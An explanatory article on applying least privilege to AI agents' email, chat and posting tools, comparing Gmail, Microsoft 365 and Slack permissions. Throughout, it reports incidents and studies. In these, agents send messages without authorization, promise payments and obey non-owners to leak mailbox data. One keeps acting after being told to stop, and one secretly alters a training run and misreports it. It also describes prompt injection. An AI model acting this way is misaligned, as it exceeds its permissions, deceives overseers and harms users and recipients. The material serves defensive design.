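# Least privilege for the email, messaging and web-posting tools of autonomous AI agents

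## What a communication tool is, and what least privilege asks of it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page, run code or save a file. A communication tool is any tool whose use puts words or files in front of people or other agents. This includes tools for email and chat, as well as web posts, comments, calendar invitations and web forms, since these also deliver text to somebody. Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that a program or person should hold only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. An agent whose task is to send one email to one person should therefore be able to send that email and do little else. Mail services commonly grant much broader permissions.

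### The path of one email

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to email the office's accountant the total of the March invoices. The agent has access to the manager's mailbox, where the invoices are.

The host, the software that runs the agent, passes this request to the model with a description of each available tool. The model only produces text, so to find the invoices it writes a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox. The host runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model adds up the amounts and writes another call, to the sending tool. The arguments are the accountant's address under "to", a subject line and one sentence of body text, with "cc", "bcc" and attachments left empty.

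When the model calls a tool, nothing has been sent or posted yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centers its review of 89 sources on this step. It argues that the model's call is a proposal, and that some other part of the system has to decide whether to carry it out.

If nothing intervenes, the host sends the message to the mail service along with a credential, a digital token proving that the agent may use the account. The credential carries one or more scopes, named permissions such as "send mail" or "read mail". Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary sending scope does not specify the recipient or the task. The mail service checks the token, accepts the message and passes it to the accountant's mail server. That server puts the message in the accountant's inbox, and the manager can no longer control it.

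A check can sit at several points along this path. The review counts at least six, and each has different information to work with.

| Where the check sits | Information available there | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and the arguments | Misses calls that take another route |
| In the host | The task, the earlier steps, any sub-agents | Works only within one agent framework |
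| Around the sending tool | Every field of this message | Misses side effects hidden inside the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the mail service | The account, the operation, the token's permissions | May have no record of what the user asked for |
| In the operating system or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) | Which programs may reach the network | Cannot tell a wanted email from an unwanted one |
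| In the mail service itself | The credential and the operation | Often identifies only the credential's holder |

A check close to the model has plenty of context but little power to enforce anything, while the mail service can refuse a message outright but has little context, with no record of the March invoices, for example. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend layering several checks. The rules that these checks enforce, in code outside the model, form a sending policy, which allows, blocks or holds each outgoing message.

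*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a tool's limits should be enforced outside the model in terms of the trusted computing base, the part of a system on which all its other protections rest. In an ordinary computer, that part behaves the same way every time, but a model's behavior varies. If a model correctly refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

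### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege as one of eight design principles for secure computer systems. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A large part of their reasoning was that giving a program few permissions limits the damage from accidents. When somebody misuses a permission, there are also fewer programs to examine. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for applying the same principles to agents. Under its version of least privilege, any extra right an action needs should lapse as soon as the action is over.

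Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once, before anyone installs it. An agent has no fixed purpose, so the right permissions become known only when the user states the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs nothing else on the site or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. Someone, or some program, must work out the new permissions, and by this time the agent has already taken in text that other people wrote. Wiping the agent's memory is the secure choice,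 but it loses useful context.

A program can also misuse a permission it legitimately holds. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which occurred at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file, and the billing information was lost.

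The compiler was using both the user's authority and its own, and it had no way to mark which it was using for which file. Hardy found no faulty line of code, and the code had been correct until somebody granted the extra permission. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. A user without any right to the billing file would have had no such token to pass on.

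An agent that handles a manager's mail is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds the manager's authority to send and reads text from anyone who writes in. For the invoice errand, the closest equivalent to a capability would be a tool that can send only to the accountant.

Misdirected requests usually reach agents through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text placed in its material and follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. David C attributes the problem to the way language models receive instructions and reading matter as one run of text, with no enforced boundary between them. This makes the model an "inherently confusable deputy"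 and a complete fix unlikely. Developers have still greatly reduced the success rate of such attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser test scenarios, and in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Surapani and colleagues accept that this kind of training helps, but they object that a residual failure rate of a few percent, tolerable where only the quality of a text is at stake, is too high for actions that nobody can reverse, because the attacker can try again.

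### What sets sending apart

If an agent damages a file, someone can usually restore the old version. But a mistaken email stays in the recipient's inbox even if the agent sends a correction.

Actions of this kind are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and the company's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Those last two figures cover every kind of call, not just sending, and nearly half the calls were software engineering. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls. Anthropic also could not tell whether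 some of the actions were simulated, or whether a customer had people reviewing messages at a later stage.

In the same study, sending meeting reminders to participants was among the kinds of work in which agents acted most independently. It scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. So agents already send some messages with little supervision, and many of these are probably just as routine.

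Another difference is that a message also affects its recipient. The office manager accepted some risk by choosing to use an agent, but the accountant never agreed to any and has no settings to change. The message is also sent in the manager's name, so if the agent gets a total wrong, the mistake appears to the accountant to be the manager's.

An agent acts on a mailbox but also reads text from strangers there, which is why attacks on agents so often arrive through it. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the invoice errand, because the invoices come from suppliers, who have no right to send mail from the manager's account. Surapani and colleagues propose a milder rule: the agent may keep its sending tool after reading outside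 text but needs fresh authorization before using it. They also propose that the agent get the owner's approval again each time it messages an outsider, makes a payment or deletes something.

### Five levels of privilege

The same review names five levels at which a designer can narrow what an agent may do. All five apply to the invoice email.

The broadest is the tool inventory, the set of tools the model can call. The errand requires only a mailbox search and a way to send email, so the host can leave out the company chat, the calendar and the blog. A web browser needs particular care because an agent with one can reach people through any web form, even without an email tool.

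The host can also limit access at each step of a task. The agent doesn't need the sending tool while it is finding invoices and adding them up, so the host can keep that tool off until there is a total to report, then switch it off again after one message. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a research system that filters an agent's tools step by step in this way. If the manager had only asked what the total was, no step would have needed the sending tool.

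Limits on arguments are finer. The sending policy can require that the "to" field hold the accountant's address, that "cc" and "bcc" stay empty and that nothing be attached. A common form is the recipient allowlist, a list of the only addresses, domains or channels an agent may write to. Surapani and colleagues say an email tool should separate drafting from sending, internal recipients from external ones, and addresses that somebody approved from addresses that the model inferred. The last distinction matters because, if the manager's old mail contains two people with the accountant's first name, the model may pick the wrong one and send a well-formed email to a stranger. Even with argument checks, a message to the right person can still contain customer data left over from a different task.

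How much data a tool returns to the model is separate from what the model may send. A mailbox search could return the full text of every message that mentions an invoice, including bank details and months of earlier conversation, or it could return only the supplier, date and amount for each. In the second case, the model has no bank details to put into an email by mistake and far less text from strangers to read.

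The remaining level is delegation, when the main agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent. A sub-agent that adds up amounts needs only those amounts and no permission to send email. One that sends the email needs the finished sentence and the address, but not access to the mailbox. If the main agent passes on its whole credential, the mail service receives a valid token, which doesn't show that the sub-agent was only supposed to add up amounts. Zhang and colleagues propose a design, AgentSandbox, built around this kind of separation. A persistent agent keeps the user's personal information, while a temporary agent deals with the outside world. The temporary agent receives only what the task requires and ends with the task.

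Each of these limits will sometimes block a message that the manager wanted to send. For example, if the accountant moves to a new firm and writes from a new address, the allowlist blocks the reply. Surapani and colleagues want designers to measure these false denials and the burden on users, as well as the attacks that a mechanism stops. They also want them to measure delay, fit with existing identity systems and the quality of the records the mechanism keeps. They note that researchers have no agreed way to score any of these.

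If an agent sends 200 messages each working day and a rule wrongly holds one in fifty, that causes four interruptions a day and about a thousand a year, possibly in a year without a single attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that users switch off security mechanisms that get in their way, or never adopt them. Surapani and colleagues observe that people who face too many approval requests begin to approve them mechanically, or tell the system to remember their approval, which restores the broad permission that the control had removed.

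## Emails and chat messages that agents sent without permission

An agent can send a damaging message even when no attacker has misled it. After ordinary requests, agents have posted private figures to colleagues, emailed strangers and promised money. Most accounts of these incidents come from people who wrote publicly about their own agent or a message they received. They usually describe the message clearly but are vague about why the agent sent it. Researchers have produced similar messages in tests and recorded more of what led to them.

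### Reports and replies that reached the wrong readers

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to write a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells the story from Mac's account in Business Insider. Mac gave the agent read-only access and told it to send the reports only to him, in "My Personal Exec Team", a group chat he shared with his agents. On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report to "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack. Mac found out when his head of product wrote to him, assuming that he had meant to post the company's bank balance.

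*Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a Grok Bot, made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, published a post under the name of its user, Mac. The post showed his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. When Mac complained, the bot replied that it would delete the post if it was still up, but at least one colleague had already read it.

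Read-only access kept the agent from moving money but did not limit where it could send the figures. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could post to his colleagues even though its task never required it. Separate connections for each agent would have prevented this, as would a recipient allowlist containing only the private group chat. Mac had told the agent to report only to him, but no code enforced that rule. Afterwards he disconnected everything, including his calendars, banking and payments.

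An incident at Meta in March 2026 had a similar cause and much larger effects. An engineer used an internal agent to analyze a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent posted an answer to the forum without authorization. A second employee followed its advice, and for nearly two hours employees without the right clearance could reach systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The company said that nobody had misused user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

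The Meta agent that headlines called "rogue" only posted on a forum. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* traces the story to company communications and an incident report. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", according to Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). The spokesperson added that a footer identified the post's author as a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by making other checks.

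That defense is partly fair, since a person made the change that exposed the data. But the footer only identified the answer as machine-written, so readers couldn't tell from it that no one had checked the answer. If the agent had been able to read the forum but not post there, the analysis would have gone back to the engineer who asked for it. That engineer might have caught the mistake, or might have posted the same bad advice by hand.

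### An assistant that sent first, and kept copies

Instinct is an invite-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology. Users text it requests, which it carries out using their email, calendar and other accounts. In August 2026 one of its testers, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, wrote that it had "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She then disconnected her email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her but does not identify the recipient or the task, so the assistant may have misread a request or may have acted without one. In either case, if the assistant had been allowed to write drafts but not send them, Stanton could have decided whether to send the email.

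Another tester, Claire Vo, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the bot said it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The summary could have come from those copies, without any new access to her mailbox. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, instead reports continued access to inboxes, in a description written by an AI. A third tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct would not delete his Gmail records until its developers, after public complaints, added a tool for doing so.

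Revoking a credential stops an agent from reading new mail or sending from the account, but it does not delete text the agent has already copied. If the agent still has a chat tool, it can send that text in a chat message. A limit on how long the assistant may keep mail would have dealt with Vo's problem, and a limit on sending, Stanton's.

In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported one user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account. That claim alone is not enough to establish what the user asked for or what the agent sent.

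### Agents that wrote to strangers

The largest published batch of unwanted email from AI agents comes from AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives agents computers, a group chat and an open-ended goal. One goal in 2025 was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents began promoting it to charities. For a later goal, they built a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

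AI Village's organizers reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. Most contained factual errors or inventions. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. The organizers did not say how many of these contained errors.

The agents' errors grew as they wrote more emails. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it declined the tool in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over tens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1 made that claim while its notes still recorded the rejection. In the puzzle emails, some agents stayed accurate for the first five to ten messages and then began to invent users and testimonials. The organizers judged Gemini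 2.5 Pro's seven emails truthful.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between addresses that somebody approved and addresses that a model inferred. A sending policy that refused inferred addresses would have stopped most of the 300 attempts, although most of those emails would have reached nobody anyway. The policy would still have let through a false claim sent to a charity's real address. A cap on volume would have helped with the puzzle emails, because some agents became less accurate with repetition, but Sonnet 4.5 made things up from its first message. Only someone who knew about Heifer's refusal could have caught the false endorsement.

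On Christmas Day 2025, the Village's goal was random acts of kindness. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers and found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the sequence from the project's public logs. The agent reported finding the address and, about six minutes later, reported that it had sent the email. It confirmed this by noting that the number of messages in its "Sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59. It had no comparable check on whether Pike would want the message, and he responded with a furious public post. The agent had already written to two other programmers that morning.

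Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied that each agent had a Google Workspace account because the project studies how well agents do real work, such as organizing events. The organizers then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith acknowledged that the organizers should probably have done so during the poverty goal. Willison objected mainly to letting agents write to strangers without human review, and less to their errors. He first thought disabling the accounts would be better than adding an instruction. He then noted that the agents also had unrestricted computers with browsers, so they could reach people without the Workspace accounts. A firm limit would therefore have had to cover the web as well.

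Nobody had told these agents not to contact strangers, so their emails were unwelcome but broke no rule. *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, an article in Tom's Guide, reports that AI agents have emailed researchers to discuss AI consciousness. It is also unclear whether those emails were unauthorized, because an owner may well have asked for them.

Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. One evening he asked an agent on Tasklet, a platform from the startup Shortwave, to arrange it. While he slept, the agent texted people connected with the event, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it secured a speaking spot. Against Heyneman's instructions, it also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for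 a corporate sponsorship. He found out when he woke up, and he could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

Heyneman needed a hold on any message that accepted a price, but such a rule is hard to write because the promise can appear anywhere in ordinary text. An allowlist of recipients would not have fit the task, because the agent's job was to find people he did not yet know. Withholding his credit card would not have helped either, because the agent could promise the money with only a messaging tool. Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, suggests letting an agent draft freely but having it check with a person before it sends.

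An agent may also turn to email when a task has stalled. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorized emails to finish a task. If the host enables the sending tool only for steps that need it, a stalled agent has to report that it could not finish. Users will find this annoying, but they will learn about the problem before any outside recipient does.

### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

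Once an agent has its own email address and chat account, people other than its owner can send it requests. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos* by setting up six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging channels, memory and tools. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, with email, an account on the chat service Discord, and no restrictions on its tools. Each also had an owner who configured it and controlled its permissions.

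Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents, and many of the researchers tried to make something go wrong. The agents answered routine email themselves and referred suspicious messages to their owners. The agents' independence was limited, because people prompted most of their actions and the software's scheduled tasks often failed to run.

A researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it for a list of recent emails. Ash returned a file listing the sender's address and subject of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When he made a further request, Ash gave him the full text of nine emails that were also unrelated to him.

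In another trial, the team filled a mailbox with messages from an invented owner, "Danny", and put an agent named Jarvis in charge of it. Jarvis sent emails containing Danny's unredacted Social Security number, bank account number and medical details to a researcher posing as Danny's colleague. Jarvis had permission to read the whole mailbox and reply to anyone, which was enough to expose everything in it.

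A better limit would depend on who is asking. When someone other than the owner messages the agent, the host could let it search only that person's own correspondence. This is close to the rule David C relayed, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. That rule was too strict for the invoice errand, but here it would block little legitimate work, since a stranger has no right to read the owner's mail. The host would have to identify people by their verified accounts, because anyone can choose any display name.

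Another incident happened because Ash had a broad permission instead of a narrow one. A researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, but it could change anything on its machine. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup and reported success. The owner had to reinstall the setup and found the message still in the online mailbox. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that revealed the secret's existence. A tool for deleting one message would have been safer and more useful than the broad permission.

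The agents refused some requests. An agent named Doug declined to set up a meeting with its owner because the request looked suspicious, but it gave away the owner's private email address in the same exchange. In another trial, an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues looked for individual failures and did not try to measure how often they occur. They also chose an early, loosely configured system. Their results are good evidence of what unrestricted access permits, but little evidence of how the same models would behave with narrower permissions.

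### Agents that report wrongdoing

Some models have contacted outsiders after finding what looked like a crime in company files. Anthropic described this behavior in its 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. In tests where the user was involved in serious wrongdoing and the model had a command line and a prompt telling it to take initiative, it frequently took drastic steps, including emailing journalists and law enforcement.

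In later experiments, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, 2025) staged misconduct in a range of settings and found that the rate of reporting differed widely between model families. Prompts that nudged the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did additional tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent more obvious alternatives to reporting. The last result complicates least privilege a little. Removing the email tool prevents outside reports by email, but also removing every other tool could leave an agent with fewer harmless ways to respond. A designer might therefore keep one narrow channel open, for example to a company's legal team.

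In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder closing a startup. Marcus asks it to tell the investors that $180,000 is left to distribute. The company's accounts hold about $217,000, and the files list a $35,000 "consulting fee" to Marcus. The company's lawyer has told Marcus not to send any notice until she approves the figure.

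In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices to all 11 investors. When an investor questioned the amount, it drafted a reply that left out the payment to Marcus. Marcus later asked it to remove the payment from the company's list of assets, and it did. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it sent the notices, found stronger evidence of fraud and passed the facts to the lawyer over Slack. Marcus told it to stop taking actions, but while he was away it wrote to investors and warned them not to rely on the notice.

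A sending permission that expired after the first round of notices would have stopped that warning. A recipient allowlist would not have, since the agent had just written to the same investors on Marcus's orders. The case also shows a weakness of least privilege, which is that it depends on who sets the permissions. The warning was accurate and could have protected the investors, but if Marcus controls the sending policy, tight limits keep the fraud hidden. A company could instead give control of the policy to someone other than the agent's user, and let the agent contact the lawyer but not the investors. That would have allowed the Slack message and blocked the later email, leaving the disclosure to a person with a professional duty to deal with it.

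Limits on what an agent can send do not prevent every leak or misleading message. Lynch and colleagues also describe agents that coached a human to disclose confidential information, so that the human did the sending. In another scenario, a project lead had restricted an agent in one channel to posting experiment updates. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, posted that a training run had finished without errors but left out that it had secretly altered the run, which it admitted only under direct questioning. The agent was allowed to post that update, and a limit on who may post where does not affect whether a post is true. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models did not do so in 200 runs.

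Training has reduced some of these behaviors. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress against the blackmail seen in its 2025 tests. Their own results from summer 2026 show that leading models could still send messages against a user's orders in scenarios designed to provoke such behavior.

### Why the cases give no rate, and how they sort by cause

These published cases cannot show how often agents send messages without permission. Nobody knows how many messages agents send in total, or how many unauthorized ones went unnoticed or seemed too trivial to report. Stanton's innocuous email, for example, is public only because she chose to post about it. Anthropic's count of apparently irreversible tool calls does not give the rate either, because it does not separate messages that users wanted from any they did not.

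Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and tuned them against particular models. The experiments also use small samples. If a model shows a behavior in none of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval they use still extends to about 16% for that one scenario. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's result of 11 in 20, the interval is roughly 34% to 74%. Neither range applies to an agent answering routine office mail.

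The causes are somewhat easier to compare, though the published accounts of several real-world cases support only a best guess. None of the sending cases here clearly shows an agent losing an instruction partway through a task, though Heyneman's comes closest. The case of the agent that deleted thousands of messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, is not among them because that agent sent nothing.

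| Cause | Case | What reached people | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction misread | Mac's finance agent | Personal bank figures, in the company's Slack | No Slack connection for that agent |
| Instruction misread (probable) | Meta's internal agent | Unchecked technical advice on a forum | Permission to read the forum but not post |
| Instruction lost (possible) | Heyneman's agent | A promise to pay 24,000 francs | A hold on messages that accept a price |
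| Over-persistence | Claude Opus 4.6 in tests | Emails sent to finish a task | Sending tool off except at steps that need it |
| Over-persistence | GPT-5.5 in the fraud simulation | A warning to investors after an order to stop | Sending permission that expires after the notices |
| Wrong person obeyed | Ash and Jarvis | Other people's emails and an invented owner's bank details | Mailbox search restricted to the requester's own correspondence |
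| Invented content | AI Village's outreach | A few dozen emails, from a batch with mostly false or mistaken claims | Review by someone who knows the facts |
| Goal left too open | AI Village's email to Rob Pike | An unwanted thank-you note | No sending to strangers, by email or browser |
| Unknown | Instinct | One email in Stanton's name | Permission to draft but not send |

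## The account an agent sends from and what its credentials allow

A permission to save drafts but not send them would have stopped the email that Instinct sent without checking. Microsoft 365 has such a permission, although it also lets a program read, change and delete the user's mail. In Gmail, every permission that lets a program save drafts also lets it send them. The damage an agent can do by mistake therefore depends on the mail service, as well as on whose account the agent uses and what its credential covers.

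### Borrowed accounts, application credentials and separate mailboxes

The simplest arrangement is for an agent to send from its user's account. The office manager signs in and approves a list of permissions, and the agent then acts as the manager. Microsoft calls this delegated access. The accountant sees the manager's name and address, and only the text can identify the message as an agent's work.

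With app-only access, a program signs in with its own credential, and no user has to be present. A company might choose this for a service that sorts all employees' mail. The credential can cover every mailbox in the company, so an agent could send a message under the name of an employee who has never used it.

An agent can also have its own mailbox and its own name. It then reads only the mail that people send it and the files they share with it. But a separate mailbox does not limit whom the agent writes to. AI Village's agents had their own accounts, and one of them still emailed Rob Pike.

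| | User's account | Application credential | Agent's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a recipient sees | The user's name | The name of whichever employee the program sends as | The agent's name |
| What a mistake can reach | Whatever the permissions cover in one person's mailbox | Every mailbox the credential covers, possibly the whole company's | Mail sent to the agent and files shared with it |
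| How access ends | The user or an administrator withdraws the agent's grant | An administrator withdraws the permission or removes the program | An administrator blocks or deletes the agent's account |

### What an OAuth scope does

OAuth is the standard most mail and chat services use to give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The developer declares the scopes the program needs. The user approves them on a consent screen, or an administrator approves them for the whole company. The service then issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. The service refuses any request the token's scopes don't cover.

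Access tokens usually expire within hours. A program that needs access for longer uses a second, longer-lived token to fetch new ones. On Microsoft's services, the program needs the offline_access scope to get this second token, which lets it keep its access while the user is away. If the user withdraws consent, the program can no longer renew its access, though on some services an access token it already holds works until it expires.

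The user normally consents once, when connecting the agent, and the scope granted then covers every later task. A manager who grants a sending scope so that the agent can email one invoice has also allowed it to send every later email until somebody revokes it.

### Gmail has no scope for drafts alone

Google publishes the full list of Gmail scopes, with a one-line description of each. These are the ones that matter most for an agent that handles mail:

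| Scope | Reading | Saving drafts | Sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, no message text | No | No |
| gmail.readonly | All messages and settings | No | No |
| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes | Yes |

An agent that holds only the gmail.send scope can send a message but can't look through the mailbox for something to put in it. Two sub-agents could therefore split the invoice errand, one with gmail.readonly and the other with gmail.send.

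Gmail also has scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail. One scope lets an add-on manage drafts and send email, but only when the user interacts with it. This restriction brings the scope close to least privilege, although it still allows sending.

Google classes the gmail.send scope as "sensitive" and gmail.readonly as "restricted", which is a stricter category. Developers who keep restricted data on their servers must pass a security assessment. These categories mainly protect the mailbox owner rather than strangers who might receive a mistaken email, so a scope's category is a poor guide to the harm an agent could do by sending.

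### Microsoft separates writing from sending

Programs access mail, calendars and files in Microsoft 365 through an interface called Microsoft Graph. Microsoft divides its main mail permissions differently than Google does, and most come in both a delegated and an application form.

| Permission | Delegated form | Application form |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | The user's mail, without message text or attachments | The same, for all mailboxes |
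| Mail.Read | The user's mail | Mail in all mailboxes |
| Mail.ReadWrite | Create, read, update and delete the user's mail, but not send it | The same, for all mailboxes |
| Mail.Send | Send as the user | Send as any user |

An agent with Mail.ReadWrite can save a finished reply in the drafts folder, but the mail service will reject any attempt to send it. This rejection does not depend on the model's judgment or the host's code.

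The application forms of these four permissions always need an administrator's consent, but the delegated forms do not. An employee can therefore let an agent send as them without IT's approval, unless the company has tightened its settings.

Mail.Send is much more dangerous as an application permission. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* points out that it lets a program impersonate anyone in the company, including the chief executive. Administrators often grant it to a script that only needs to send from one address, because they are short of time or don't know of an alternative.

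The alternative is role-based access control (RBAC) for Applications, which Microsoft launched in December 2022 for Exchange Online, its mail service. Office 365 for IT Pros gives the example of a script that emails reports on the health of Microsoft's services. The administrator registers the script as an application but does not give it the Mail.Send permission in Entra, Microsoft's system for accounts and sign-in. In Exchange, the administrator creates a record that points to the application and defines a "management scope", a filter that selects the permitted mailboxes. A final command gives the application the right to send within that scope, so the script can send only from the chosen mailbox.

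The filter in this example matches the mailbox's display name. If someone later gave a second mailbox the same name, the script could send from that one too, so filtering on a property unique to the mailbox would be safer.

Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains that permissions granted in Entra add to those granted in Exchange. If an administrator confines an agent to one mailbox in Exchange but leaves an old company-wide Mail.Send grant in Entra, the agent can still send as anyone in the company. Microsoft's command for testing the setup ignores grants made in Entra, so it can report that the agent can't send from a mailbox when it can.

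Permission changes also take time to apply, because Exchange caches an application's permissions for 30 minutes if the application is idle and for up to two hours if it is active. An agent that is busy sending wrong messages may therefore keep its old permissions for up to two hours, so an administrator can't rely on editing its role to stop it quickly.

Confining an agent to one mailbox doesn't limit whom it can email. To restrict recipients, Microsoft suggests adding a mail flow rule that works as an allowlist.

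### In Slack, membership can limit where a bot posts

Slack issues bot tokens and user tokens, and *Bot and user tokens explained* (Ussery, 2026) describes how they differ. A message posted with a bot token appears under the app's name. When an app uses a user token, Slack treats the action as the person's own. The message carries that person's name, and the app can see every channel the person can see. Both types of token can have chat:write, the scope for posting messages.

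Salesforce's *Permission Scopes* notes that a bot with only this scope can post in channels where it is a member. It cannot post in a direct conversation between two other people. Whoever adds the bot to channels therefore decides who can hear from it. If Shane Mac's finance agent had used a bot token, and nobody had added the bot to "Exec-team", it could not have posted his bank balance there. The post appeared under Mac's name, as it would with a user token.

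Two additional scopes weaken these protections. Slack's *chat:write.public scope* lets an app post in channels it has not joined, and its *chat:write.customize scope* lets the app post under a different username and picture. An agent that reports to one team does not need either scope.

A Slack bot token keeps working when the person who installed the app leaves the company, while an app built on user tokens stops when Slack deactivates that person's account. Ussery presents this as an advantage of bot tokens, and for a scheduled report it is, but it also means that a forgotten agent can go on posting after the only person who understood it has left.

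### Choosing scopes for an assistant that prepares replies

Suppose the office manager wants an assistant to read new mail early each morning, pick out what is urgent and draft replies. The manager will check and send them.

On Microsoft 365, the assistant needs only the delegated form of Mail.ReadWrite, plus offline_access so that it can work before the manager signs in. The company should leave out Mail.Send and permission to change mailbox settings, which include rules that forward mail. It should also leave out permission to write to the calendar, because creating an event with attendees sends them invitations.

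This set of permissions is still broader than the task requires. It covers years of old mail, but the assistant needs only this morning's messages and perhaps the earlier ones in each thread. The assistant never needs to delete mail, but every Microsoft mail permission that allows it to create drafts also allows deletion. The assistant could also change a draft that the manager had written, and the manager might send it without rereading it. Changing mail that is no longer a draft requires a separate permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, which the assistant doesn't need.

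On Gmail, the smallest set of scopes is gmail.readonly alone. The assistant can sort the mail and show suggested replies in its own window, but the manager has to copy each one into Gmail, which many people would soon find tiresome. Adding gmail.compose lets the assistant save the replies as drafts in Gmail, but the credential then also permits sending mail to anyone in the manager's name.

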